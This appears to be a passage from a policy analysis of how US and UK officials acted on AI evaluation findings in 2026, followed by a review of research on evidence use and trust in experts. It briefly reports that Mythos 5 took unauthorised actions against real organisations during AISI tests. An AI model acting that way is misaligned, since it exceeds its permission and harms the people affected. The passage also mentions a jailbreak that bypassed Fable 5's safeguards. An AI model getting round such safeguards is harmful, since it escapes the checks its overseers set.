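In June American officials went much further, again acting on a company's finding. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN, 2026) reports that Amazon then told the government it had found a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards and gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Bessent personally, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026).

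On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing export controls on Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic now needed permission before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model, wherever that person was. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic disputed that the finding was serious, calling the jailbreaks "simple" and saying that other public models had similar ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to persuade officials in three phone calls but failed, according to Politico, as cited in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter described in Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, he said that Anthropic had promised to deter and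 address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

This is the clearest instrumental use of a finding by either government in 2026. The finding came first, officials cited it, and within days they had restricted a particular product. But a ban on foreign users would have dealt with only part of the danger, because a jailbreak works for an American criminal as well as for a foreign one. Officials probably chose export controls because they had that power, though Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about whether they could use it this way.

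Politics could also explain some of it. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation. But later that month the White House asked OpenAI, which was not involved in the dispute, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request, citing one unnamed source, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then confirmed it publicly. The administration's security worries therefore went beyond its dispute with Anthropic.

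Amazon was not an independent tester. It was Anthropic's largest investor and ran the model on its own servers, so it knew the product well and stood to lose money if the government banned it. That makes its warning more believable in one respect, though Amazon also builds competing models. CAISI's role is unknown. Lutnick wrote on X that "we have worked closely with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not mention CAISI, but it is the part of his department that analyses AI models, so it may well have tested Fable before he lifted the controls.

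### The White House takes control of testing

Before Mythos, the Trump administration had favoured rapid innovation with few safeguards. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing a New York Times story, reported that by early May the administration was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first, without the power to block it.

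The order Trump signed in June roughly followed that approach. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, describes a voluntary preview in which the government sees a model before any other outsider. The threshold for qualifying is classified.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, though CAISI kept testing models internally. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times that relies mostly on unnamed sources. The sources also said that the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI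 was already doing.

Its leadership was changing at the same time. In April the White House had asked a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days after he started, and some officials attributed the request to the feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. Arvind Raman, who heads NIST, has been acting director since then.

By August the administration had a testing framework, which Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described, citing several unnamed sources. The government gets 30 days to review a model before release, and officials from several parts of the administration share the review. The framework covers only closed models, which the public can't download, and does not clearly define the key terms "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk". The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to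 Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so outsiders can't tell what result would count against a model. Also in August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would start reporting to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology policy director. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to help manage the centre. This account makes the change look less like a takeover than the Journal's sources had suggested. Both officials were unnamed, and each spoke for one side. In November, two unnamed former officials told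 the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report to the White House informally. Critics quoted in the AP's report fear that the administration could alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps funding.

All this happened under President Trump, who publicly rejects guardrails on AI and in September dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". His officials' conduct can be reconciled with these views because he objects to binding rules, especially international ones, and a private review lets officials intervene when a particular model worries them without committing them to do so again. His position may also be changing. On 9 October his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

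### The dispute over British access

American control over who sees a new model soon affected AISI. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of partners that did not include AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a published letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes his explanation that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The letter is evidence for these facts, but not for Anthropic's reason for the decision. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*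 notes that AISI had been allowed to test the previous model, Mythos 5, even though it was also restricted to selected American organisations. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's July tests. Those actions may have made Anthropic more cautious, but they don't explain why American organisations received the new model.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. Politico cited two anonymous sources, one of them a senior American official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (*Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). OpenAI declined to comment.

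According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the American official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If so, Britain's access was only delayed, which would fit with AISI having tested both Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It would also mean that American officials planned to use test results to repair weaknesses before anyone else learned of them. But nobody has shown publicly that the request was the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1.

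On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report without confirmation from the White House or the companies. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on the record that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He credited several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*.

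Narayan confirmed less than the Telegraph reported. Gemini is a Google model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed any wider loss of access, so they did not say exactly what had been restored. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

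### Britain and the United States compared

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' yearly funding | £66 million, before an increase in October | About $10 million |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Permanent director | Acting director |
| Route to the head of government | AISI's directors write to the Prime Minister | Senior staff report to White House offices, according to unnamed officials |
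| Public reports | Regular, with sensitive details withheld | Halted in June |
| Head of government's public position | Wants international guardrails | Rejects them |
| Strongest action on a single finding | Open letter to business | Export controls on two models |

AISI has the better position in almost every row of the table, but the American government took the strongest action. The two governments' handling of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows why. By one peer's account, AISI had found ways around both models' safeguards, but British ministers could only give advice. In Washington, a similar finding from a company reached a cabinet secretary whose colleague at the Commerce Department could restrict the models by letter. The developer was also American, so it could not easily ignore the department.

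The two evaluation teams are also close to their leaders in different ways. AISI's directors told Burnham what they thought, and he asked them to publish it. CAISI's staff are moving closer to the decision-makers, who stopped them from publishing. Working in the White House may get a finding read sooner, but it also makes it easier for officials to ignore the finding without outsiders knowing.

Britain and the United States differ in their laws, their leaders, their evaluators' budgets and the number of AI companies they host. Any of these differences could explain what their governments did, and two countries are too few to show which matters most. The evidence is also uneven, because AISI publishes much of its work and ministers cite it by name, while CAISI's recent work is secret. CAISI could have influenced the decisions on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 without leaving much evidence in the public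 record.

The comparison can still rule out some simple explanations. Officials do not always need a well-funded government evaluator to act, since Bessent and Lutnick acted on what companies told them. A respected evaluator with access to the prime minister is also not enough to get a dangerous model restricted.

Changes within one country are more informative, because more stays the same. Between January and June 2026, the United States had the same president and a small testing body throughout, but its government went from resisting oversight to taking models offline. Mythos is the most obvious cause. The officials who changed course in those months had heard about its abilities from Anthropic, but it is not publicly known whether they had also seen a CAISI evaluation.

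## What do studies of research use say leads officials to use evidence?

When asked what helps officials use evidence, officials and researchers usually name personal contact, good timing and relevance to a decision that officials face, and their answers have changed little in more than twenty years. But few studies have measured whether improving any of these makes officials use evidence more. Most of the research comes from health policy and none of it concerns AI evaluations, so applying it to a team such as AISI is an extrapolation.

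### Two communities

In 1979 the American social scientist Nathan Caplan argued that researchers and officials live in separate communities with different aims, rewards and timescales. Newman, Cherney and Head's *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* quotes his description of officials as practical people "concerned with obvious and immediate issues", while social scientists, in his account, cared about pure science. An academic may spend two years on a question and win promotion by publishing the answer, but an official may need advice by Friday and find a rough answer on time more useful than a careful one that comes too late.

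Early surveys gave Caplan's theory some support, because officials in several countries said they seldom acted on academic research. Newman, Cherney and Head tested the theory on a larger scale in Australia by surveying 2,084 public servants between 2011 and 2013 and interviewing 126. More than 60% of survey respondents had drawn on academic research in something they had written during the past year, but only 28% said they always or usually adapted it for policy. Answers covered the whole scale, so the researchers concluded that officials fall along a spectrum, from those who work closely with academics to those who ignore them.

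The sample was not random, since managers often passed the questionnaire on to their staff. The results also do not refute part of Caplan's claim, because an official can read plenty of research and still find it too slow. One interviewee imagined academics offering to report on the hospital system in two years and commented, "who gives a damn, basically".

A more serious problem for Caplan is that officials are not a single community. Politicians want re-election, civil servants want promotion, and they work under different rules. A senior education official told the Australian researchers that elected politicians "don't have to be evidence-based". Others said their superiors chose a policy first and then asked for research to support it, which is symbolic use. An evaluation team that convinces the civil servants in its own department may therefore do little to convince the minister.

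AISI does not fit Caplan's account well either, since its researchers work inside government and one of them has advised a prime minister. If distance were the main obstacle, working inside government would remove much of it. Some distance is useful, though. The British Academy's *Public trust in science-for-policymaking* (2024) argued that politics properly aims to win support for rival programmes while science aims to produce knowledge, and that scientific advisers' independence needs protection.

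### The reviews of 2002 and 2014

In 2002, Simon Innvaer and colleagues published the first large review of what officials say about using research. It covered 24 interview and survey studies of health officials. *New directions in evidence-based policy research*, a later comparison of reviews, lists what the officials most often said had helped: personal contact with researchers, timely and relevant work, good-quality work with clear recommendations, and research that confirmed current policy. The main barriers were a lack of contact, late or irrelevant research, and mutual mistrust.

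Innvaer's team concluded that the interviews gave only limited support to common beliefs about what helps officials use research. They also warned that personal contact might encourage officials to use research selectively, according to the summary in *Individual and institutional capacity-building for evidence-informed health policy-making in Iran*. For example, an official who knows a researcher well can ask her only for findings that support his position.

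Innvaer then joined Kathryn Oliver and three others to update the review. *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers* (2014) included any policy field and any kind of respondent. They screened 6,879 records and kept 145 studies from over 59 countries. Health was still the most common topic, but some studies dealt with criminal justice, drugs, traffic or conservation.

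Over two thirds of the studies reported that contact, collaboration and relationships helped officials use evidence, making this the most frequently mentioned factor. Within that theme, the most common barrier was timing and opportunity, which appeared in 42 studies. Relationships help with timing because an official who already knows a researcher can call her on the day a question comes up. Some of the studies described useful contact that was unplanned.

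The other common barriers were more practical. Officials could not obtain research, could not find any relevant to their problem, or lacked the time, money or training to use it. Thirty-four studies mentioned officials' weak research skills. Only 12 discussed political pressure, finances and competing priorities, and only three mentioned the media. Officials also valued researchers more if the researchers were clearly non-partisan.

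### Why the counts are weak evidence

Those low numbers for politics are hard to believe. In 2026 a feud with the Pentagon, a cyberattack and a change of prime minister all affected how governments handled AI findings, and health ministers probably face similar pressures. The way researchers collected the evidence probably explains part of why the numbers are so low.

Most of the 145 studies recorded what people believed or remembered. Only 14 reported documentary proof of how officials had used evidence, and 11 reported direct observation. Researchers were among the respondents in 49 studies, where they often outnumbered the officials. A researcher whose report was not used knows that she never met the minister, but she is less likely to know that he had already promised his party something else. Officials also have reason to misreport why they did not use research, since it is more comfortable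 to say that it came late than that they did not want it.

Oliver and colleagues also counted how many studies mentioned a factor, not how much difference it made, so a factor mentioned in 100 studies may matter less than one mentioned in three. They did not assess the studies' quality, so weak studies counted as much as strong ones. Thirteen of the 145 were themselves reviews, so they may have counted some original studies more than once.

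Even a strong link between officials' contact with researchers and their use of research would not show that contact causes use, because officials who already like evidence are more likely to befriend researchers. Testing for causation takes an experiment that assigns contact at random, as a later trial in the US Congress did.

The two reviews largely agree, and so do studies from very different countries. Oliver and colleagues were suspicious of this agreement because they expected barriers to differ between poor and rich countries, and between prisons and hospitals. They suggested that the answers looked alike because the researchers had all used similar methods. If interviewers everywhere ask officials what stops them using research, lack of time will be near the top of every list.

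The reviews are more convincing about what officials need in order to use evidence than about what leads them to use it. Timing and relevance are close to necessary, because a finding cannot change a decision that has already been made, and it does not help if it addresses the wrong question, however good the science is. Contact with researchers is not necessary, because an official can act on a report by someone she has never met.

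### Research since 2020

The belief that contact helps has led to many schemes. *What works to promote research-policy engagement?* (Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) identified 1,923 activities to bring researchers and officials together or put research in front of officials. They were run by 513 organisations, most of them British, and only about 6% had been evaluated. The largest group of activities spread research through means such as policy briefs, newsletters and conferences. Participants liked these, but the few evaluations found little evidence of an effect on policy. A summary on the Government Science and Engineering blog, *What works to promote academic-policy engagement* (2022), said there was "no evidence" that the growth in activity had led officials to use more evidence. This mostly reflects the lack of evaluations, and some of the schemes may work well.

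A direct update of the 2014 review, *What factors influence evidence use in policy?* (2026), covers 2,199 studies published between 2012 and 2022, about 15 times as many as its predecessor. The relevance of the evidence has replaced contact as the most commonly reported factor, and organisational matters such as resources, skills and support from managers come second. This shift may reflect a change in what researchers chose to ask about, and counting more studies still doesn't show how much each factor influences officials.

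*What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making* (Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues, 2025) is the most useful recent review because it looks for studies that measure whether helping officials leads them to use evidence more. The British Foreign Office paid for the review, and the 2025 version was a preprint awaiting publication by the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social policy. Despite decades of research on the subject, the reviewers found only 18 studies that compared officials who received some kind of help, such as training or easier access to research, with an estimate of what would have happened without it.

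Giving officials better access to evidence had small positive effects, but did not necessarily make them better at interpreting or applying it. Training showed promise for improving their skills. Most findings rested on one or two studies because researchers had measured such different things. Most studies also did not track whether changes in skills or motivation led officials to use evidence differently.

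Nduku and colleagues also concluded that research briefs alone rarely change beliefs, and that active collaboration drives policy impact. The first conclusion fits the small effects of access to research. The second is stronger than so few controlled comparisons can support, although the review also drew on many qualitative studies from poorer countries. The research since 2020 does not overturn the older list of factors, but it makes it harder to claim that any of them has a large effect. It also gives evaluation teams a good reason not to rely on sending out reports.

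Researchers can also follow one decision from beginning to end, which can reveal the influence of politics. In health policy, *Mapping the Qualitative Evidence Base on the Use of Research Evidence* found 68 studies, 21% of its total, whose main aim was to understand the role of research in a particular decision or policy change.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

A list of barriers does not explain how they affect one another. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, offered an account that does. They argued that scientific information is more likely to lead to action when its users see it as credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Their earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), defines the terms:

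- **Credibility** means that the user thinks the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- **Relevance**, which the paper calls salience, means that it bears on a choice the user faces and arrives at the right time.
- **Legitimacy** means that the user thinks the process behind it was unbiased and fair, and took account of the concerns of the people involved.

All three depend on the audience's judgement, so one ministry may find a report credible while another does not. Few officials can check the science themselves, so most judge it by how the experts worked, who took part and whether the organisation has been right before.

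Cash and colleagues claim that information usually fails if it falls below a minimum level of any one of these qualities. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, was a large scientific exercise that governments mostly ignored because its scientists answered questions the governments were not asking. In its early years, the UN's climate panel took great care over credibility, but developing countries questioned its legitimacy because few of their scientists took part.

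One of their successful cases comes from Nebraska, where farmers were draining an aquifer. Farmers and water managers chose the questions, such as what would happen if the authorities capped pumping. Federal scientists helped build the model and had their work peer reviewed. A local farm adviser and the manager of the water district carried questions and results between the two groups, and were answerable to both. Several districts in Texas had no such go-betweens. Their managers were ready to limit pumping, but had no model to help them persuade local people.

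The theory rests on case studies, mainly from environmental policy. *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of eruption warnings, reports that there are more than 30. Cash and colleagues do not say how high the minimum levels are, so the theory is hard to prove wrong. Whenever officials ignore a finding, someone can say afterwards that it must have lacked one of the three. The theory is more useful as a checklist for people planning a study than as a way to predict what officials will do.

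It also helps show how improving one quality can weaken another. Suppose AISI wants to test whether a model could shut down a hospital's computers. If health officials help design the simulated network, the test will address a question they have. But if their department is also asking for money for cyber defence, the Treasury may suspect them of choosing a network that is easy to attack, which would make the result less credible. AISI could exclude the health officials, but then it might spend months testing a network unlike any real hospital's.

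If AISI invites the model's developer to help, the company's engineers can spot mistakes in the set-up, and the company is more likely to accept the result as fair. Members of Parliament may think it less fair, because the company has helped to evaluate its own model. CAISI's move towards the White House involves a similar trade-off, in which it gains relevance but loses some legitimacy.

The three qualities do not always conflict. A Pacific climate centre studied by Cash and colleagues built local rainfall and river data into its forecasts, which made them more believable and more useful to the islands' water managers. Similarly, hospital engineers could tell AISI which machines still run old software, which would make the test more realistic and more relevant.

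### What carries over to AI evaluation

Relevance and timing probably carry over best to AI evaluations, because they depend more on how governments make decisions than on the subject of the research. A minister considering a cyber security bill can do much more with a result about attacks on company networks than with a general score of a model's capability.

Slow publication, the usual complaint about research, is less of a problem for AI evaluations than results going out of date. AISI published its Mythos findings within a week, faster than any academic journal could, but a newer version of Mythos soon beat the score AISI had first reported. Officials may have to act before a second team can repeat a test, or wait for a confirmed result about a model that nobody uses any more. Cash and colleagues also count a finding as badly timed if it comes too early, before there is a law or budget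 for it to influence.

A larger difference is that AI evaluators withhold sensitive details. An official who doubts a published health study can ask another scientist to read it, but one who doubts an AI evaluation often has to trust the testers or do without the findings. Officials in the private briefings may still have better access to evidence than most health officials get, while a member of Parliament has little more than the public summary.

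The reviews mostly concern contact between researchers and officials. In AI, the heads of companies also have contact with officials, as Amazon's reportedly did with Bessent over Fable 5. If personal contact makes officials more likely to use a finding, it may do so whether the finding comes from an independent tester or from someone with something to sell.

The older research describes nothing quite like AISI's dependence on companies. Oliver's respondents complained that officials could not get access to research, whereas AISI can have trouble getting access to the model it needs to test, as it did with Mythos 5.1. Drug regulators also rely on companies for much of their evidence, but they can refuse to license a drug if the company does not supply it. AISI has no such power, so a developer can prevent a finding by withholding the model, however good the relationship between the testers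 and the minister.

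## How do officials judge whether to trust an evaluation team?

Officials in one Australian study judged experts by their competence, integrity and support for the government's goals. AISI does well on competence, but its integrity is easier to question because ministers set its remit and AI companies decide whether it gets unreleased models to test. These doubts matter more when AISI advises officials on what to do than when it reports a test result, because following advice takes more trust.

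### What Australian health officials wanted from experts

Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, interviewed 18 civil servants, four current or former ministers and four ministerial advisers in New South Wales and Victoria about how they found and assessed public health researchers. Most of these officials came from cases where influential researchers had seen government use research, so the sample leaves out officials who ignore research.

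Haynes and colleagues sorted the answers into competence, integrity and benevolence. *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age* traces a similar division to Aristotle, who thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will.

Officials saw understanding how government works as part of competence, along with scientific ability. All the ministers and advisers, and two thirds of the civil servants, preferred researchers who had this understanding. One civil servant had asked a researcher to help him evaluate a programme and received a framework too impractical to use.

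Integrity meant independence, sincere motives and faithful reporting of research. Everyone interviewed agreed that advice had to match the evidence. One minister said, "If it's going to be twisted and manipulated, leave that to me!" Politicians also distrusted researchers who exaggerated a problem to win money for their own research centres.

For these officials, benevolence meant being committed enough to the government's policy to stand by it through compromises, or at least not to attack it in public. This is narrower than the usual sense of goodwill towards others. They kept people who might hold a hostile press conference out of private discussions. Once they had settled on a policy, they seldom worked with researchers who were not "on our side".

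An expert can easily fail one of these standards by meeting another. A researcher who publishes whatever she finds has integrity, but a minister may see her as a risk. None of the officials responded positively when the interviewers suggested that researchers might help hold governments to account.

### How role and timing changed what mattered

Ministers and their advisers cared more than civil servants about how an expert would look to the public. Six of the eight ministers and advisers mentioned public perceptions of a researcher's independence, compared with four of the 18 civil servants. Six of the eight also thought sincere motives very important, compared with only about a quarter of the civil servants. One civil servant said he didn't mind if a researcher enjoyed publicity, as long as the research supported what she said.

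The two groups also looked for experts in different ways. Civil servants mostly asked colleagues, while three quarters of the ministers and advisers relied on media profile. One interviewee said that a high media profile was worth more than ten pages of publications. If a researcher did get a meeting with a minister, civil servants or advisers first briefed the minister on the researcher's credibility. A minister's trust in an evaluation team may therefore depend largely on other people's judgments.

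Officials also wanted different experts at different stages of a policy. When deciding what to work on, they wanted people with broad knowledge and big ideas. They needed specialists when designing a programme, and experts who could persuade others when building support. In AI policy, a minister considering whether to propose a law might want AISI's director to describe the whole field, while the civil servant drafting its rules on incidents would learn more from an engineer who had investigated one.

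The study included only eight ministers and advisers, too few to give reliable percentages for politicians in general. It also concerns individual researchers, most of them outside government, so its findings may not apply to an institute inside a ministry.

### Accepting a finding and following advice

People can believe an expert's facts and still reasonably reject her advice. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* (Bennett, 2022) calls believing what an expert reports "epistemic trust" and believing that one should do what the expert recommends "recommendation trust". In its main example, a woman with breast cancer accepts her doctor's diagnosis and account of the possible treatments. The doctor recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy, which will cause months of discomfort. The woman has recently divorced and gone back to work, and she may reject the advice because she thinks the doctor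 has underestimated how much her job matters to her.

According to Bennett, a patient needs good reason to believe that her doctor understands what matters to her and bases the recommendation on it. Shared values can give her that confidence, but they aren't necessary, since a doctor who would personally choose differently can still give her good advice.

Bennett was writing about the public during the Covid-19 pandemic, but ministers face the same choice. Suppose AISI reports that a model completed a simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts. To accept this result, a minister needs to believe that the testers are competent and honest. To accept a recommendation to delay such models, she would also have to believe that AISI had given enough weight to jobs, public spending and relations with Washington. Even if she shared AISI's aims, she might think a delay would only drive developers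 away, or suspect that the rules would suit large companies better than small ones.

Technical credentials don't settle these doubts. Bennett discusses four signs of a trustworthy expert that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed in 2011: relevant qualifications, honesty, a willingness to answer objections, and agreement with other experts. He argues that honesty and a willingness to answer objections remain useful signs when an expert gives advice, but qualifications and agreement become less reliable. For example, someone can be very good at breaking a model's safeguards without knowing how much economic growth a minister would give up to strengthen them.

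AISI usually reports facts rather than recommending policy. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This lets a minister who wants rapid growth and one who wants strict regulation use the same numbers. The directors' November letter to Burnham came closer to advice. It combined a forecast with complaints about how little developers disclose, so readers had to trust the directors' judgement more than they would for a test score.

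Facts and values are not entirely separate. Bennett accepts that scientists use values when they decide whether it is worse to overestimate a danger or to miss one. AISI's staff make similar choices when they decide how long to attack a model's safeguards before reporting that the safeguards held.

Bennett requires only that an expert understand the listener's values, whereas the Australian officials wanted commitment to their policies. The officials also worried about whether the expert would keep their secrets and avoid embarrassing them. Bennett uses a separate term, "practical trust", for relying on another person's behaviour when something important is at stake, as a parent does with a babysitter. A minister may believe every number AISI publishes and still not want its staff present when she discusses a plan that might fail.

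### AISI's competence

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s technical staff include former senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. They also note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free testing software. An official who can't read code can still take some reassurance from the fact that other testers chose AISI's tools. AISI has also published a study of AI persuasion in the peer-reviewed journal *Science*.

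Working inside a department also helps AISI's staff understand government, an understanding the Australian officials valued. In the July incident, models under test acted against real organisations. This counts against AISI's ability to run tests safely, though AISI investigated and reported the failure itself.

More proof of technical skill may not reassure officials who have other doubts about an evaluation team. *'Follow the science'*, a study of public trust during the pandemic, cites earlier research showing that people generally rate scientists' competence above their integrity and benevolence, and their openness lowest. Officials may see AISI similarly, especially if they don't receive its confidential briefings.

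### Ministers' influence over AISI

AISI's independence depends mainly on ministers' restraint. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle, then Technology Secretary, narrowed AISI's remit. He said that its staff were scientists, not politicians, and that he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Ministers can therefore decide which questions AISI studies, even if they do not interfere with its findings.

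The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but the new remit excluded bias, which the institute had examined in its career-advice test a year earlier. An official concerned about discrimination could reasonably attribute AISI's silence on bias since the remit changed to its instructions rather than to the problem having gone away.

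The narrower remit probably made AISI more useful to security officials, and it moved AISI away from a subject on which the parties disagree. In the Australian study's terms, this government now sees AISI as more benevolent, while others see it as somewhat less independent. A government with different priorities could reverse both effects.

Ministers have less obvious influence over what AISI concludes. In their November letter the directors admitted uncertainty, which made their warning less dramatic. But AISI published the letter at Burnham's request, and nobody outside government knows whether he would have asked if it had undermined his policy. AISI's leaders have suggested it needs more protection. In 2024 Ilott and Leung called a legal basis "a critical step" towards giving AISI the power and independence it required.

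### AI companies' influence over AISI

An evaluator that needs access to a company's next model has a reason not to offend that company. It could describe a weakness gently, delay publication or choose tests that the company finds acceptable. Some of AISI's staff also come from the companies they test. They may go easier on former colleagues, and some may want to work there again.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, is the most prominent critic of this arrangement. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn that AISI depends on goodwill that "is no longer certain". By their count, AISI went 17 days without access, reportedly because the White House had asked companies to withhold new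 models.

These critics describe a weakness in AISI's position, but both praise its work. Neither the committee's summary nor Cavanaugh and Camilleri's article contains an accusation that AISI softened a finding. AISI has also published results unfavourable to its partners. Kyle reported in 2025 that AISI had got past the safeguards of every model it tested, and its August incident report implicated models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But outsiders can see only what AISI publishes, so they can't rule out that it has softened or omitted other findings.

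Kyle argued for close ties with the leading companies in the same Munich speech. He said AISI's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with them, and that working with them allowed the government to run scientifically informed tests. Narayan, the AI minister, told Reuters in August 2026 that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. Testing before release matters because the developer can fix faults before criminals have the model.

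Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed that companies host outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Such evaluators could see models that a company uses internally and never releases. They could also speak to staff, though this may be difficult. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

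The argument for closeness is a strong defence of access, but it does little to justify leaving access up to the companies. A law could give AISI early models without requiring it to stay on good terms with their developers. Such a law would be hard to enforce because, as the committee itself notes, most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Companies might also hand over only what the law required and stop volunteering their engineers' time. Narayan said he would consider regulation if it became the better way to protect the public.

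AISI refuses to certify models, which removes one source of pressure on its testers, since companies can't gain official approval by winning them over. Kyle also promised that testing would not be "a barrier to market access", so a bad result does a company relatively little harm. If AISI could block a release, companies would have more reason to hide weaknesses from it. The separate regulator that the committee proposes would only partly avoid this problem, because companies would know it was using AISI's evidence.

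AISI can test open-weight models without companies' permission because anyone can download them. It found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Other researchers can check the open-model half of this comparison by running the models themselves.

### Comparing AISI with other sources

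An official who doubts AISI can turn to an independent evaluator, an academic or the developer, but each has something to gain from what officials believe.

| Source | What it can examine | What it has to gain | Where officials can rely on it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government team, such as AISI | Unreleased models, if companies agree | Funding, influence, future access | Comparing different companies' models |
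| Independent evaluator, such as METR | Models and some internal records, if companies agree | Donations, attention to its subject, future access | Findings that ministers might not want published |
| Academic | Mostly models available to the public | Publications, grants, reputation | Checking methods and repeating tests |
| Developer | Everything about its own models | Sales, investment, lighter rules | Admissions that damage its own interests |

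The strongest argument for a government team is that it sells nothing. A Bloomberg Opinion column, Mint's *AI oversight*, argues that AISI has no commercial conflicts of interest and benefits from its distance from Silicon Valley. But AISI has institutional interests, since alarming findings can help it win a larger budget. The Australian politicians disliked a similar motive in researchers who talked up a disease to fund their centres. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British AI testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would give AISI another interest, because its findings could create demand for the firms it was supporting.

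METR is more independent of ministers but has similar ties to developers. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that it accepts no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. In August it announced raising $71 million in six months. But the companies do give it access to their models and large amounts of free use. Its founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* reports that it recently hired researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR also proposes rules for AI companies, so it takes positions on policy as well as reporting test results.

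Several of METR's donors belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. The Substack author Kevin Bass claims that Anthropic shares donated by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz help fund charities that support METR. Protos had not checked the claim, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of those charities, wrote that it had not received the shares. Officials can't do much with an unproven accusation, but they can ask METR for a full list of its funders and their holdings.

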